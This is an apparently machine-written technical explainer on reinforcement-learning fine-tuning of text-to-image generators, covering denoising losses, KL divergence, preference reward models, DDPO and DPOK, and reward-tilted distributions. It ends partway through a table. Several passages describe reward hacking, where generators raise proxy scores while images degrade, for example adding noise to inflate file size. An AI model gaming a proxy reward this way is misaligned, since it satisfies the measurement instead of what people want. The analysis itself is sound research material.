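# Reward fine-tuning of image generators: does optimizing outputs make a model goal-directed?

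## What is the difference between training an image generator to imitate and training it on a reward?

An image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers train it by adjusting its weights until its output resembles a very large collection of captioned pictures. Since 2023 many have added a second stage, in which they score pictures the generator produces and adjust the weights so that later pictures score higher. The score is the *reward*, and the generator before this stage is the *base model*. This second stage is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts instead of from examples to copy.

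Few people would say that a network trained to reproduce a picture collection has goals. Reward training instead pushes the same network toward high scores over thousands of updates. Much of the worry in AI safety concerns systems that pursue objectives of their own, so it is fair to ask whether reward training produces such a system or just changes the mix of pictures the network generates.

### How a generator makes a picture

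A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image remains. The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Training starts at the other end, with a real picture $x_0$. The training program picks a step $t$ at random between 1 and $T$ (they used $T = 1000$), draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and mixes the two:

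$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ is a fixed number that falls from nearly 1 at the first step (an almost clean picture) to nearly 0 at the last (almost pure noise). The network $\epsilon_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable weights, receives the noisy picture and the step number and predicts the noise that went in. Ho and colleagues trained without captions; a text-to-image model also receives the prompt $c$. The denoising loss is then

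$$L_{\text{denoise}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,(x_0,c),\,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over random draws of the step, the captioned picture and the noise. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared errors over every number in the picture. To generate a picture, the sampler draws pure noise $x_T$ and works down from step $T$ to step 1. At each step, the network predicts the noise and the sampler subtracts a portion of it. The sampler then adds a little fresh noise, except at the last step. Because of this fresh noise, the same starting point can lead to many different pictures.

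A *flow-matching model* learns a velocity field: for every half-noisy picture and every moment, the direction and speed at which the picture should be changing. Several groups proposed the idea in 2022, and by 2025 Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Flow-GRPO* (2025), could describe such models as dominant in image generation. Training again pairs a real picture $x_0$ with a noise sample, here $x_1$, but joins them by a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. Along that line the velocity is constant and equal to $x_1 - x_0$. The flow-matching loss asks the network $v_\theta$ to predict it:

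$$L_{\text{flow}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,(x_0,c),\,x_1}\,\big\|(x_1 - x_0) - v_\theta(x_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

To generate, the sampler draws noise at $t=1$ and follows the field back to $t=0$ in small steps, 40 of them by default in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model that Liu and colleagues trained. Normally it adds no noise on the way, so the starting noise and the prompt fix the picture completely. (Readers who go to the literature should watch the clock. Lipman, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Flow Matching Guide and Code*, put the noise at time 0 and the image at time 1, which flips the sign of the velocity and changes nothing else.)

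An *autoregressive image model* works like a language model. LlamaGen, which Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion*, is a clean example. An encoder divides a picture into a grid and replaces each cell with the index of the nearest entry in a learned codebook of 16,384 vectors. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels becomes 256 such indices, or tokens. A transformer, the network design behind large language models, then predicts the tokens one after another, row by row, from the prompt and the tokens already in place, and a decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels. If $q_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ tokens and $q_{<i}$ all those before it, the loss, as *From Prediction to Perfection* (2025) writes it in slightly different notation, is

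$$L_{\text{AR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,c)}\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(q_i \mid q_{<i}, c)\Big]$$

which is small when the network gives high probability to the token that really comes next. The tokens need not be discrete. *NextStep-1* (2025) presents a 14-billion-parameter autoregressive model that produces continuous tokens by way of a small flow-matching component, so the families overlap at the edges. In what follows "autoregressive" means the ordinary, discrete sort.

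### What imitation aims at

Each of these losses measures prediction error on real pictures, and none of them uses the generator's own finished pictures. Diffusion and flow-matching training doesn't produce finished pictures. The network learns to make better predictions on noised copies of real pictures, and it generates its own only after training.

What do these errors add up to? *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook-length treatment, describes generative training as closing the gap between two probability distributions, that of the data and that of the model. The usual measure of such a gap is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For distributions $p$ and $q$ over a set of outcomes $x$,

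$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose that, for the prompt "a cat", 80% of the pictures in the collection are photographs and 20% are drawings, ignoring any other differences. If a generator produces equal numbers of photographs and drawings, the divergence of the data from the model is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.5) \approx 0.19$. The divergence is zero only when the generator also produces 80% photographs and 20% drawings.

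The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Measured from model to data, the same pair gives about 0.22. The gap is much larger for a generator that produces only drawings. Its divergence from data to model is infinite, because the collection contains many photographs and the generator assigns them zero probability, while its divergence from model to data is only $\ln(1/0.2) \approx 1.61$. Imitation corresponds to the data-to-model direction, which is why, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* explains, it forces a model to put some probability wherever the data has any.

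For autoregressive models, minimizing the loss above is exactly the same as minimizing the divergence from data to model. The connection is less direct for the other two. Ho and colleagues derived their loss from a bound on the likelihood of the data, then dropped the derived weights on different noise levels because this produced better pictures. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the change improved FID, a measure of the statistical distance between generated and real pictures, from 13.51 to 3.17 (lower is better). Reweighting changes which errors a limited network reduces first, but it does not change the ideal solution, because a network that makes the best possible prediction at every noise level is optimal under any weighting.

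In flow-matching, many straight lines from different pictures cross at the same half-noisy point. The network's input doesn't identify which line the point came from, so its best prediction is the lines' average velocity. *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) identifies this conditional average as the method's target field, and Lipman and colleagues show that training on single lines gives the same gradients as training on the average. Following the average field turns the noise distribution into the data distribution.

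The imitation loss is lowest when the generator's pictures have the same distribution as the training collection, and it gives no picture extra weight for the effects it would have. A beautiful photograph of a cat and a dull one count equally if they are equally frequent in the data. Human taste can still influence the model through the choice of data. Sun and colleagues, for example, first trained LlamaGen on 50 million captioned images, then fine-tuned it on 10 million more of high aesthetic quality. Curators chose the more attractive images, and the network learned to imitate them.

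### What a reward changes

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, state the other objective in one line:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c),\; x_0 \sim p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)}\big[\,r(x_0, c)\,\big]$$

In reward training, the trainers choose a distribution $p(c)$ and draw a prompt $c$ from it. The generator, whose distribution over pictures for that prompt is $p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)$, produces a finished picture $x_0$, which receives a reward $r(x_0, c)$. The trainers adjust the generator to raise the average reward. The formula for this average uses the generator's own output in place of the data distribution.

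In the cat example, let the reward be 1 for a drawing and 0 for a photograph. The perfect imitator, at 80% photographs, scores 0.2 on average, and a generator that produces only drawings scores 1. Nothing in $J$ keeps the mix close to the collection's. Many trainers add a constraint by subtracting a penalty $\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})$, where $p_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's distribution and the KL coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily departures from it are penalized. (Liu and colleagues apply the penalty at each denoising step.) This is the second direction of the divergence, which stays finite even if the generator stops producing photographs altogether. In the example, the penalty for doing so is 1.61 times $\beta$, which the gain in reward may outweigh.

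File size is a clear example of the difference. Black and colleagues fixed the resolution at 512 by 512 pixels and used the image's size after JPEG compression as the reward, minimizing it in one experiment and maximizing it in another. Captions on the web rarely state an image's file size, so the base model has had almost no chance to connect words with file size, and no prompt will reliably produce a small file. But the reward is easy to compute by saving the image and reading off its size. The trainers need no examples of good outputs, and they don't need to differentiate the JPEG algorithm, because the policy-gradient methods in the next section use only the score.

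### The rewards in use

Unlike JPEG size, most rewards require training data, because usually only people can judge whether a picture has what they want, and asking a person about every picture during training would be far too slow. Researchers therefore train a second network to predict people's judgments. This network is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for what people want that can differ from what they actually want.

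The oldest reward model in common use is the LAION aesthetic predictor. It builds on CLIP, a network trained on captioned images to represent pictures and text as lists of numbers, with matching pairs close together. The predictor applies a linear formula to CLIP's representation of a picture. Its makers fitted the formula to 176,000 human ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. Black and colleagues note that the highest-rated images in that set are mostly artwork. The predictor does not take the prompt as input, so an attractive picture can score very well even if it doesn't match the prompt.

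Human-preference models take the prompt into account and learn from comparisons instead of ratings. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected prompts written by real users, with 4 to 9 generated pictures for each. Trained annotators rated every picture for agreement with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness and then ranked the set, which yielded 136,892 compared pairs over 8,878 prompts. For PickScore, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, put a free generator on the web, showed visitors two pictures for their own prompts, and recorded their choices. The training set holds 583,747 of these examples from 4,375 users.

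Both models turn comparisons into scores by the same formula. The predicted probability that a person prefers picture A to picture B is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred. Training only ever compares pictures made for the same prompt, so the absolute level of a score has no fixed meaning.

On Pick-a-Pic's test set, PickScore scored 70.5% at predicting users' preferences, compared with 68.0% for human annotators, 61.1% for ImageReward, and 56.8% for the LAION predictor, which did no better than random guessing. This measure gives half credit when either the user or the model declares a tie and the other does not. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman, which is true only in a narrow sense, because the annotators were the researchers' friends and colleagues and didn't know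 what the original user had in mind. On its own test set, ImageReward agreed with the annotators 65.1% of the time, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other. Accuracy is limited because tastes differ, and a generator trained on such a score is optimized for something like an average opinion.

HPS, short for Human Preference Score, is the third widely used preference model. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) introduced the version most often used in experiments and its training data, which compares pictures from nine generators and the COCO collection of captioned photographs. *HPSv3* (2025), which presents its successor, counts 798,000 choices over 434,000 images in that data. It also reports that the older set contains generated pictures and low-quality real ones but no high-quality photographs, so the model never learned to recognize images at the top of the scale. To fill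 the gap, its makers added 57,759 good real images, taking the top tenth of each category as scored by an aesthetic predictor, which is itself a proxy for human judgment.

A vision-language model, which takes in a picture and answers in text, can judge generated pictures without new human labels. Black and colleagues used a model called LLaVA to write a short description of each picture, and a similarity measure called BERTScore to compare the description with the prompt. The reward is higher when the description includes more of the prompt's content, which requires LLaVA to recognize that content in the picture. Later judges often skip the description. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists several that output a score directly or use the probability the vision-language model assigns to a particular answer.

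The last kind of reward, the *verifiable reward*, follows a fixed rule. GenEval is a benchmark of prompts that ask for particular objects in particular numbers, colors and positions. An object detector finds the objects in the picture, and a program checks them against the prompt. In the training setup of Liu and colleagues, the reward for counting is $1 - |N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number the prompt asked for and $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number detected. If the prompt asks for four cups and the detector finds three, the picture gets 0.75. It can receive the rest of the reward, for position and color, only if the count is right.

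The reward for text-recognition accuracy is similar. The prompt asks for a sign with certain words on it, software reads the sign in the picture, and the reward is $\max(1 - N_e/N_{\text{ref}},\,0)$, where $N_e$ is the smallest number of single-character edits that turn the text as read into the requested text and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is now the number of characters requested. If the software reads "BAKERV" when the prompt asked for "BAKERY", the reward is 0.83. Calling either reward "verifiable" slightly overstates its reliability, because the rule is exact but the detector and the text reader are trained networks that make mistakes. Every reward on this list can go up while the pictures get worse, which is called reward overoptimization or reward hacking.

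### Being optimized and optimizing

Reward training optimizes a generator by selecting weights that produce high-scoring pictures. It does not follow that the generator itself optimizes, meaning that it selects its outputs by their expected effects. Similarly, a locksmith optimizes a key for a lock by filing it until it turns the lock, but the key is not trying to open it.

Kirstain and colleagues tested a system that uses PickScore to choose among finished pictures, without training any generator on it. For each prompt, they made a batch of pictures by varying the starting noise and adding stock phrases to the prompt, then kept the picture that PickScore rated highest. Human raters preferred these to the ordinary model's pictures, with a win rate of 71.4%. This system selects its output by evaluating the candidates each time it runs. If PickScore were replaced with a rule that favors small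 files, the next picture it chose would be the smallest file in the batch.

A generator fine-tuned on PickScore doesn't run the scorer when it makes a picture, so replacing or deleting the scorer doesn't affect its pictures until someone trains it again. A pipeline that runs the scorer during generation could be equally good at producing pictures people like, but changing the scorer would affect its output immediately. Even this pipeline uses only the score of the current picture. A system that chose pictures for their effect on the viewer, or on its own later training, would differ from both.

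Swapping the scorer does not show whether the trained generator is itself goal-directed. Training could in principle produce a network that represents a proxy for the reward and searches for outputs that satisfy it. Changing the external scorer would not affect that internal search. A high reward is not enough to show that the search exists, because a generator without it would also earn a high reward.

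## How is denoising treated as a decision process and trained with reinforcement learning?

To raise the average reward, training has to make high-scoring pictures more probable, so the trainers need to know how a small change in the weights changes the probability of a given picture. An autoregressive model provides this directly, as a product of token probabilities. For a diffusion model, the probability of a finished picture $x_0$ adds up every sequence of noisy pictures that could have ended in it:

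$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\; dx_1 \cdots dx_T$$

Nobody can compute this integral for a real model. The methods of 2023 differ mainly in how they get around it.

### The whole picture as one action

One option is to keep the imitation loss and change what the generator imitates. The generator makes a batch of pictures, a reward model scores them, and training continues on those pictures, with the high scorers counting for more. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, did one round of this with Stable Diffusion v1.5. Human labelers judged about 27,000 of its pictures as good or bad matches for simple prompts such as "A green colored dog". A small network built on CLIP learned to predict these judgments as a reward between 0 and 1. Fine-tuning then minimized

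$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[-r(x_0,c)\,\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{web}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\big]$$

In the first term, a generated picture with a reward of 0.9 counts three times as much as one with 0.3. The second term, with weight $\lambda$, trains the model to imitate pictures from the web. In half of the side-by-side comparisons with the original model, at least seven of nine raters thought the fine-tuned model's pictures matched the prompt better. FID, which measures the distance from real pictures, worsened from 13.97 to 16.76. Training on the labeled pictures alone, without the web pictures or a further set of unlabeled generated ones, raised it to 26.59.

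Black and colleagues ran the same procedure for many rounds, each time sampling from the latest version of the model, and called it *reward-weighted regression*. Instead of the raw reward, they used a weight proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. The standard justification is that if the trainers want to maximize the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the model that produced the samples, the best distribution is that model's own distribution multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled to sum to one. In the earlier example of a generator that draws 20% of its cats and photographs the rest, with a reward of 1 for drawings and $\beta = 1$, each drawing gets 2.72 times the weight of a photograph. After one perfect round 40% of the cats are drawings, and after two rounds 65%. Black and colleagues also tried a cruder rule that keeps only the best tenth of the pictures, and it did about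 as well.

Reinforcement learning models such problems as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of states, the actions available in them, a rule for the transition from one state to the next, and a reward. The *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. In reward-weighted regression, the process has a single step, with the prompt as the state and the finished picture as the action.

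The policy is therefore $p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)$, the integral that nobody can compute. Reward-weighted regression replaces its logarithm with the denoising loss, a simplified version of a bound on that logarithm. Black and colleagues conclude that the procedure has no proper theoretical justification and optimizes the average reward "very approximately". Their objection matters because real training stops after a few hundred updates per round, and during those updates a lower denoising loss on an image doesn't guarantee a matching rise in that image's probability. A perfect network trained to convergence on the weighted loss would still reproduce the reweighted distribution.

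### One action per denoising step

Black and colleagues' own method, *denoising diffusion policy optimization* (DDPO), treats each denoising step as an action. The table compares its decision process with the single-step version.

| | Reward-weighted regression | DDPO |
|---|---|---|
| State | prompt $c$ | prompt $c$, step number $t$, noisy picture $x_t$ |
| Action | finished picture $x_0$ | next, less noisy picture $x_{t-1}$ |
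| Policy | $p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)$ | $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)$ |
| Transition | the process ends | $x_{t-1}$ replaces $x_t$, the step number falls by one, the prompt stays |
| Reward | $r(x_0,c)$ | 0 until the last action, then $r(x_0,c)$ |

The process starts with a prompt and pure noise $x_T$. In DDPO's process, the transition only copies the action into the next state, whereas in a typical decision process the environment also affects the next state. For example, when a robot pushes a cup, friction affects where the cup stops. Since the only reward comes at the end, the expected total reward equals the average reward $J(\theta)$ that the trainers want to raise.

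The advantage of splitting the process up is that each step has a simple probability. At step $t$ the network's noise prediction determines a mean $\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)$, and the sampler adds Gaussian noise of fixed size $\sigma_t$. The log-probability of the result is therefore

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) = -\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

A program that saves every intermediate picture can evaluate this formula exactly. The probability of a route from noise to picture is the probability of the starting noise multiplied by the probability of each step. The picture's total probability, summed over every route that could produce it, is still impractical to compute. The formula requires some noise at every step, including the last, where the standard sampler adds none.

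### The gradient

Write $\tau$ for a whole route $(x_T, \dots, x_0)$ and $\nabla_\theta$ for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to every weight. The derivation rests on the identity $\nabla_\theta p = p\,\nabla_\theta \log p$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_c\!\int r(x_0,c)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\tau\mid c)\,d\tau = \mathbb{E}_c\!\int p_\theta(\tau\mid c)\; r(x_0,c)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau\mid c)\,d\tau$$

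The logarithm turns the product of steps into a sum, and the starting noise drops out because it doesn't depend on the weights. This leaves

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big]$$

where the average runs over routes that the current generator takes. The trainers can estimate it by generating pictures. The reward appears only as a multiplier, which is why even file size can serve as one. This is the *score-function gradient*, known in reinforcement learning as REINFORCE. (The "score" in the name is a statistician's term for the gradient of a log-probability and has nothing to do with the reward.)

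Because each step is Gaussian, following the gradient moves the predicted mean toward the value the sampler drew, in proportion to the reward. If rewards were always positive, even bad pictures would become more probable, though less strongly than good ones. Subtracting a baseline fixes this without changing the expected gradient, because $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ averages to zero. Black and colleagues keep a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt, then subtract the mean from each reward and divide by the standard deviation. The result is the *advantage* $A$, which is positive for pictures that score above the mean for their prompt.

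The formula averages over routes from the current weights, so it allows only one update per batch, and each picture takes dozens of network evaluations to produce. To make several updates from one batch, DDPO compares the new weights with the old weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$ that generated it:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\, A\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

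This is *importance sampling*. The ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for the changed probability of an action in a given state. It ignores that the new weights also change how often the sampler arrives at $x_t$, which an exact correction would capture by multiplying ratios along the route. The estimate is therefore good only while the new weights stay close to the old ones. To keep them close, DDPO borrows the clipped objective of proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and maximizes at each step

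$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Once a step in a good picture has become more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as probable as before, it stops contributing to the gradient. Black and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and note that DDPO needed a much narrower range than is usual for reinforcement learning tasks.

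### An update by hand

In a simple example, a generator's "picture" is a single number, the brightness of one pixel, and denoising takes two steps. The starting noise $x_2$ comes from a standard Gaussian. Each step draws the next value from a Gaussian with $\sigma = 1$, whose mean is the current value plus $\theta$, the generator's only weight. The weight starts at 0, and the reward is 1 if the final brightness exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. The gradient of a step's log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is the drawn value minus its mean, $x_{t-1} - x_t - \theta$.

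Suppose the sampler produces two pictures and the running average reward is 0.3. To simplify the arithmetic, we define the advantage here as the reward minus that average, without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Picture | $x_2$ | $x_1$ | $x_0$ | Overshoot at each step | Sum | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | +0.5, +0.4 | +0.9 | 1 | +0.7 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.3, +0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.3 |

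The gradient estimate is the average of advantage times sum:

$$\tfrac12\big[0.7\times 0.9 + (-0.3)\times(-0.1)\big] = 0.33$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, $\theta$ moves from 0 to 0.033. We can check this update because $x_0$ is Gaussian with mean $2\theta$ and variance 3. The true gradient at $\theta = 0$ is 0.39, and the update raises the chance of a bright pixel from 28.2% to 29.5%.

The last step of picture B went upward, the helpful direction, but it got the same negative advantage as the step before it because a single reward at the end doesn't show which step produced it. Such errors average out over a large batch, so training needs many samples.

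A second update from the same pictures starts at $\theta = 0.033$, where the ratios are 1.016 and 1.013 for the steps of A, and 0.990 and 1.006 for those of B. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the ratios for both of A's steps are already above the allowed range and the ratio for B's first step is below it, so none of these three steps contributes. B's last step still does, because it became more probable although its picture scored below average. It alone gives an estimate of −0.025, which lowers $\theta$ to about 0.0305. The narrow range therefore allows hardly any movement per batch. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, all four steps would count and the estimate would be 0.32.

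### DDPO's results

Black and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4, sampling in 50 steps. The three rewards were for small JPEG files, large JPEG files, and high ratings from the LAION aesthetic predictor. The prompts for the two file-size rewards used all 398 animal categories in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and those for the aesthetic reward used 45 common animals. DDPO generated 256 pictures per iteration. The basic version made one update from all of them, while the importance-sampled version split them into four groups of 64 and made one update per group.

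DDPO reached higher scores than reward-weighted regression on all three rewards for the same number of scored pictures, and its importance-sampled version scored slightly higher than the basic one. Black and colleagues credit DDPO's multi-step formulation for its advantage over reward-weighted regression, but the two methods also differed in how often they collected fresh pictures, since reward-weighted regression generated 10,000 per round. To test whether this mattered, they ran reward-weighted regression with smaller, more frequent rounds. This improved its results up to a point and then made them worse, and it didn't match DDPO's final score at any setting.

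When rewarded for smaller files, the generator left out backgrounds and smoothed the animals. When rewarded for larger files, it added high-frequency noise and sharp edges, which JPEG compresses badly. When rewarded by the aesthetic predictor, it produced artistic drawings instead of photographs. No one had specified any of these changes. With further training, the large-file generator stopped producing recognizable animals. For their example pictures, Black and colleagues chose by hand the last saved version before the quality fell.

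*Universal guidance* is an alternative to DDPO that leaves the generator's weights alone and uses the reward model during sampling. At each step it estimates the finished picture and uses the gradient of the aesthetic predictor to steer sampling toward a higher rating. For the prompt "wolf", averaged over 50 pictures, the base model scored 5.95, universal guidance 6.14, and DDPO, after training on 20,000 scored pictures, 6.63. The comparison covers only one prompt because universal guidance needed almost two minutes per picture, compared with four seconds for the fine-tuned model. All three scores come from the predictor that DDPO was trained against, so they measure how well each method raises that predictor's rating and are weak evidence of how beautiful the pictures are.

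A fourth reward measured how well LLaVA's description of a picture agreed with the prompt. The prompts combined the 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. For some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", the base model never produced a correct picture. If every attempt at a prompt fails in the same way, the advantages are all close to zero and the model learns almost nothing from that prompt. Black and colleagues conclude that pictures for such prompts could improve only because training on other prompts changed the same weights.

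Like most text-to-image systems, Stable Diffusion uses *classifier-free guidance*, in which the network makes two noise predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them. In practice, the policy therefore includes this guidance as well as the network. When the researchers trained only the prediction with the prompt, results deteriorated after the first round. They think this was probably because the two predictions were no longer compatible, and they solved it by training the combined prediction that the sampler uses.

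### DPOK and the penalty for leaving the base model

DDPO has no term that holds the generator near the base model. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, independently developed a method with the same multi-step decision process and the same gradient, and added the KL penalty. (Two of the group, Ying Fan and Kangwook Lee, had applied policy gradients to small diffusion models earlier that year, with a network that tells real pictures from generated ones as the reward. Black and colleagues' derivation follows theirs.)

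Ideally the penalty would measure the divergence between the two models' finished pictures, but that again requires the integral. DPOK penalizes an upper bound:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(x_0\mid c)\big)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big)\Big]$$

The right side can be larger because two generators may produce the same pictures through different intermediate steps, and the sum counts those differences. Each term is easy to compute. With equal noise in both models, it is the squared distance between their predicted means divided by $2\sigma_t^2$. To save computation, Fan and colleagues drop the part of the exact gradient that accounts for how earlier steps affect the noisy pictures at which later penalties are computed. They report that the simplified gradient works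 well.

Their main experiments were narrower than Black and colleagues'. They trained a separate copy of Stable Diffusion v1.5 for each of four prompts, such as "A green colored rabbit" and "Four wolves in the park", with ImageReward as the reward and 20,000 generated pictures per copy. They froze the original weights and trained a small set of added ones, a technique called LoRA. They gave the reward a weight of 10 and the penalty a weight of 0.01, equivalent to $\beta = 0.001$ for a reward of weight 1. For comparison, they trained other copies by reward-weighted imitation on 20,000 pictures from the base model, also with a penalty. The DPOK models scored higher on ImageReward, and human raters preferred their pictures for both quality and agreement with the prompt.

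Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the training pictures. A model that imitates a fixed set can only become more like the best pictures in it, while a model that trains on its own latest output can learn to make pictures the base model would rarely or never make. For example, given a fifth prompt, "Four roses", the base model tended to generate pictures related to the whiskey of that name. After training, it generated flowers, and its average ImageReward rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

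In a separate test with the rabbit prompt, removing the penalty led to oversaturated colors and unnatural shapes. Black and colleagues later trained a single DDPO model on the same four prompts and reward, without the penalty, and after 20,000 pictures it beat DPOK's published scores on every prompt. This doesn't show that the penalty is useless, because they chose their own learning rate and other settings and took DPOK's scores from the paper instead of rerunning the method. For the wolves prompt, the aesthetic score also began to fall within 25,000 pictures.

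DPOK also worked with many prompts, though training took longer and needed more tuning. Training on 183 prompts from DrawBench, a set of test prompts, raised the average ImageReward from 0.13 to 0.58, while the aesthetic score barely changed, from 5.31 to 5.35. For these runs, Fan and colleagues trained another network to predict the final reward from a partly denoised image and used its prediction as the baseline. Adding this network in a single-prompt run for "A dog on the moon" raised the final ImageReward from 0.86 to 1.51.

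### A later return to the single action

The main theoretical argument for DDPO's decision process was that it gives exact step probabilities. In *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that training can do better without them. They compared several policy-gradient objectives and several ways of estimating a picture's likelihood, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model. One estimate adds up Gaussian step probabilities, as DDPO does. Another uses only the finished picture, adding noise to it again and taking the ordinary training loss, with its sign reversed, as an approximate log-likelihood.

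The second estimate trained faster and reached a higher peak. The choice of estimate mattered more than that of objective. The best combination raised the GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.95 in about 90 GPU hours, 4.6 times more efficiently than Flow-GRPO, which relies on step probabilities. It doesn't need to store intermediate pictures, and it works with samplers that add no noise.

Black and colleagues had criticized reward-weighted regression for using this kind of approximation. But Choi and colleagues put the approximate likelihood into a policy gradient with advantages, which makes pictures that score below average less probable, whereas reward-weighted regression never gives a picture a negative weight. DDPO's lead in 2023 may therefore have depended less on exact step probabilities than its inventors thought, although nobody has repeated the 2023 comparison with the newer estimate, and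 the models are different. Either way, a developer can now use policy gradients to train an image generator on a reward while treating the finished picture as a single action.

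## What does reward training do to the distribution of images?

Suppose reward training worked perfectly, with unlimited computing time and a network able to represent any distribution. If the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, a short formula gives how often each picture would appear.

### The ideal result

Fix a prompt and write $x$ for a finished picture. The trainers want the distribution $p$ with the highest value of

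$$J_\beta(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})$$

The best one is the *reward-tilted distribution*:

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_x p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

This is the result behind the weights in reward-weighted regression, with $Z$ as the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, a note about language models, proves this by rearrangement. Taking logarithms of the formula gives $r(x) = \beta\ln\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)} + \beta\ln Z$. Put this in place of the reward in $J_\beta$, and the base model cancels:

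$$J_\beta(p) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when $p$ equals $p^*$, so $p^*$ is the unique optimum.

Two images with the same reward keep their relative frequencies. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the distribution, so it doesn't matter that scores learned from comparisons have no fixed zero. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

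For a reward model such as PickScore, $e^{r_A - r_B}$ is the predicted odds that a person prefers picture A to picture B. At $\beta = 1$, the tilt multiplies the ratio of A's frequency to B's by those odds, which is a fairly gentle change. Fan and colleagues' setting for DPOK, equivalent to $\beta = 0.001$, makes the tilt much stronger. In the formula, a lead of 0.01 points then multiplies the ratio by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

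### Three pictures

Suppose that a base model can produce only three pictures for some prompt.

| | Reward | Base model | Tilted, $\beta=1$ | Tilted, $\beta=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 0 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Picture B | 1 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Picture C | 2 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Average reward | | 0.11 | 0.32 | 1.81 |
| KL divergence from base (nats) | | 0 | 0.12 | 3.7 |

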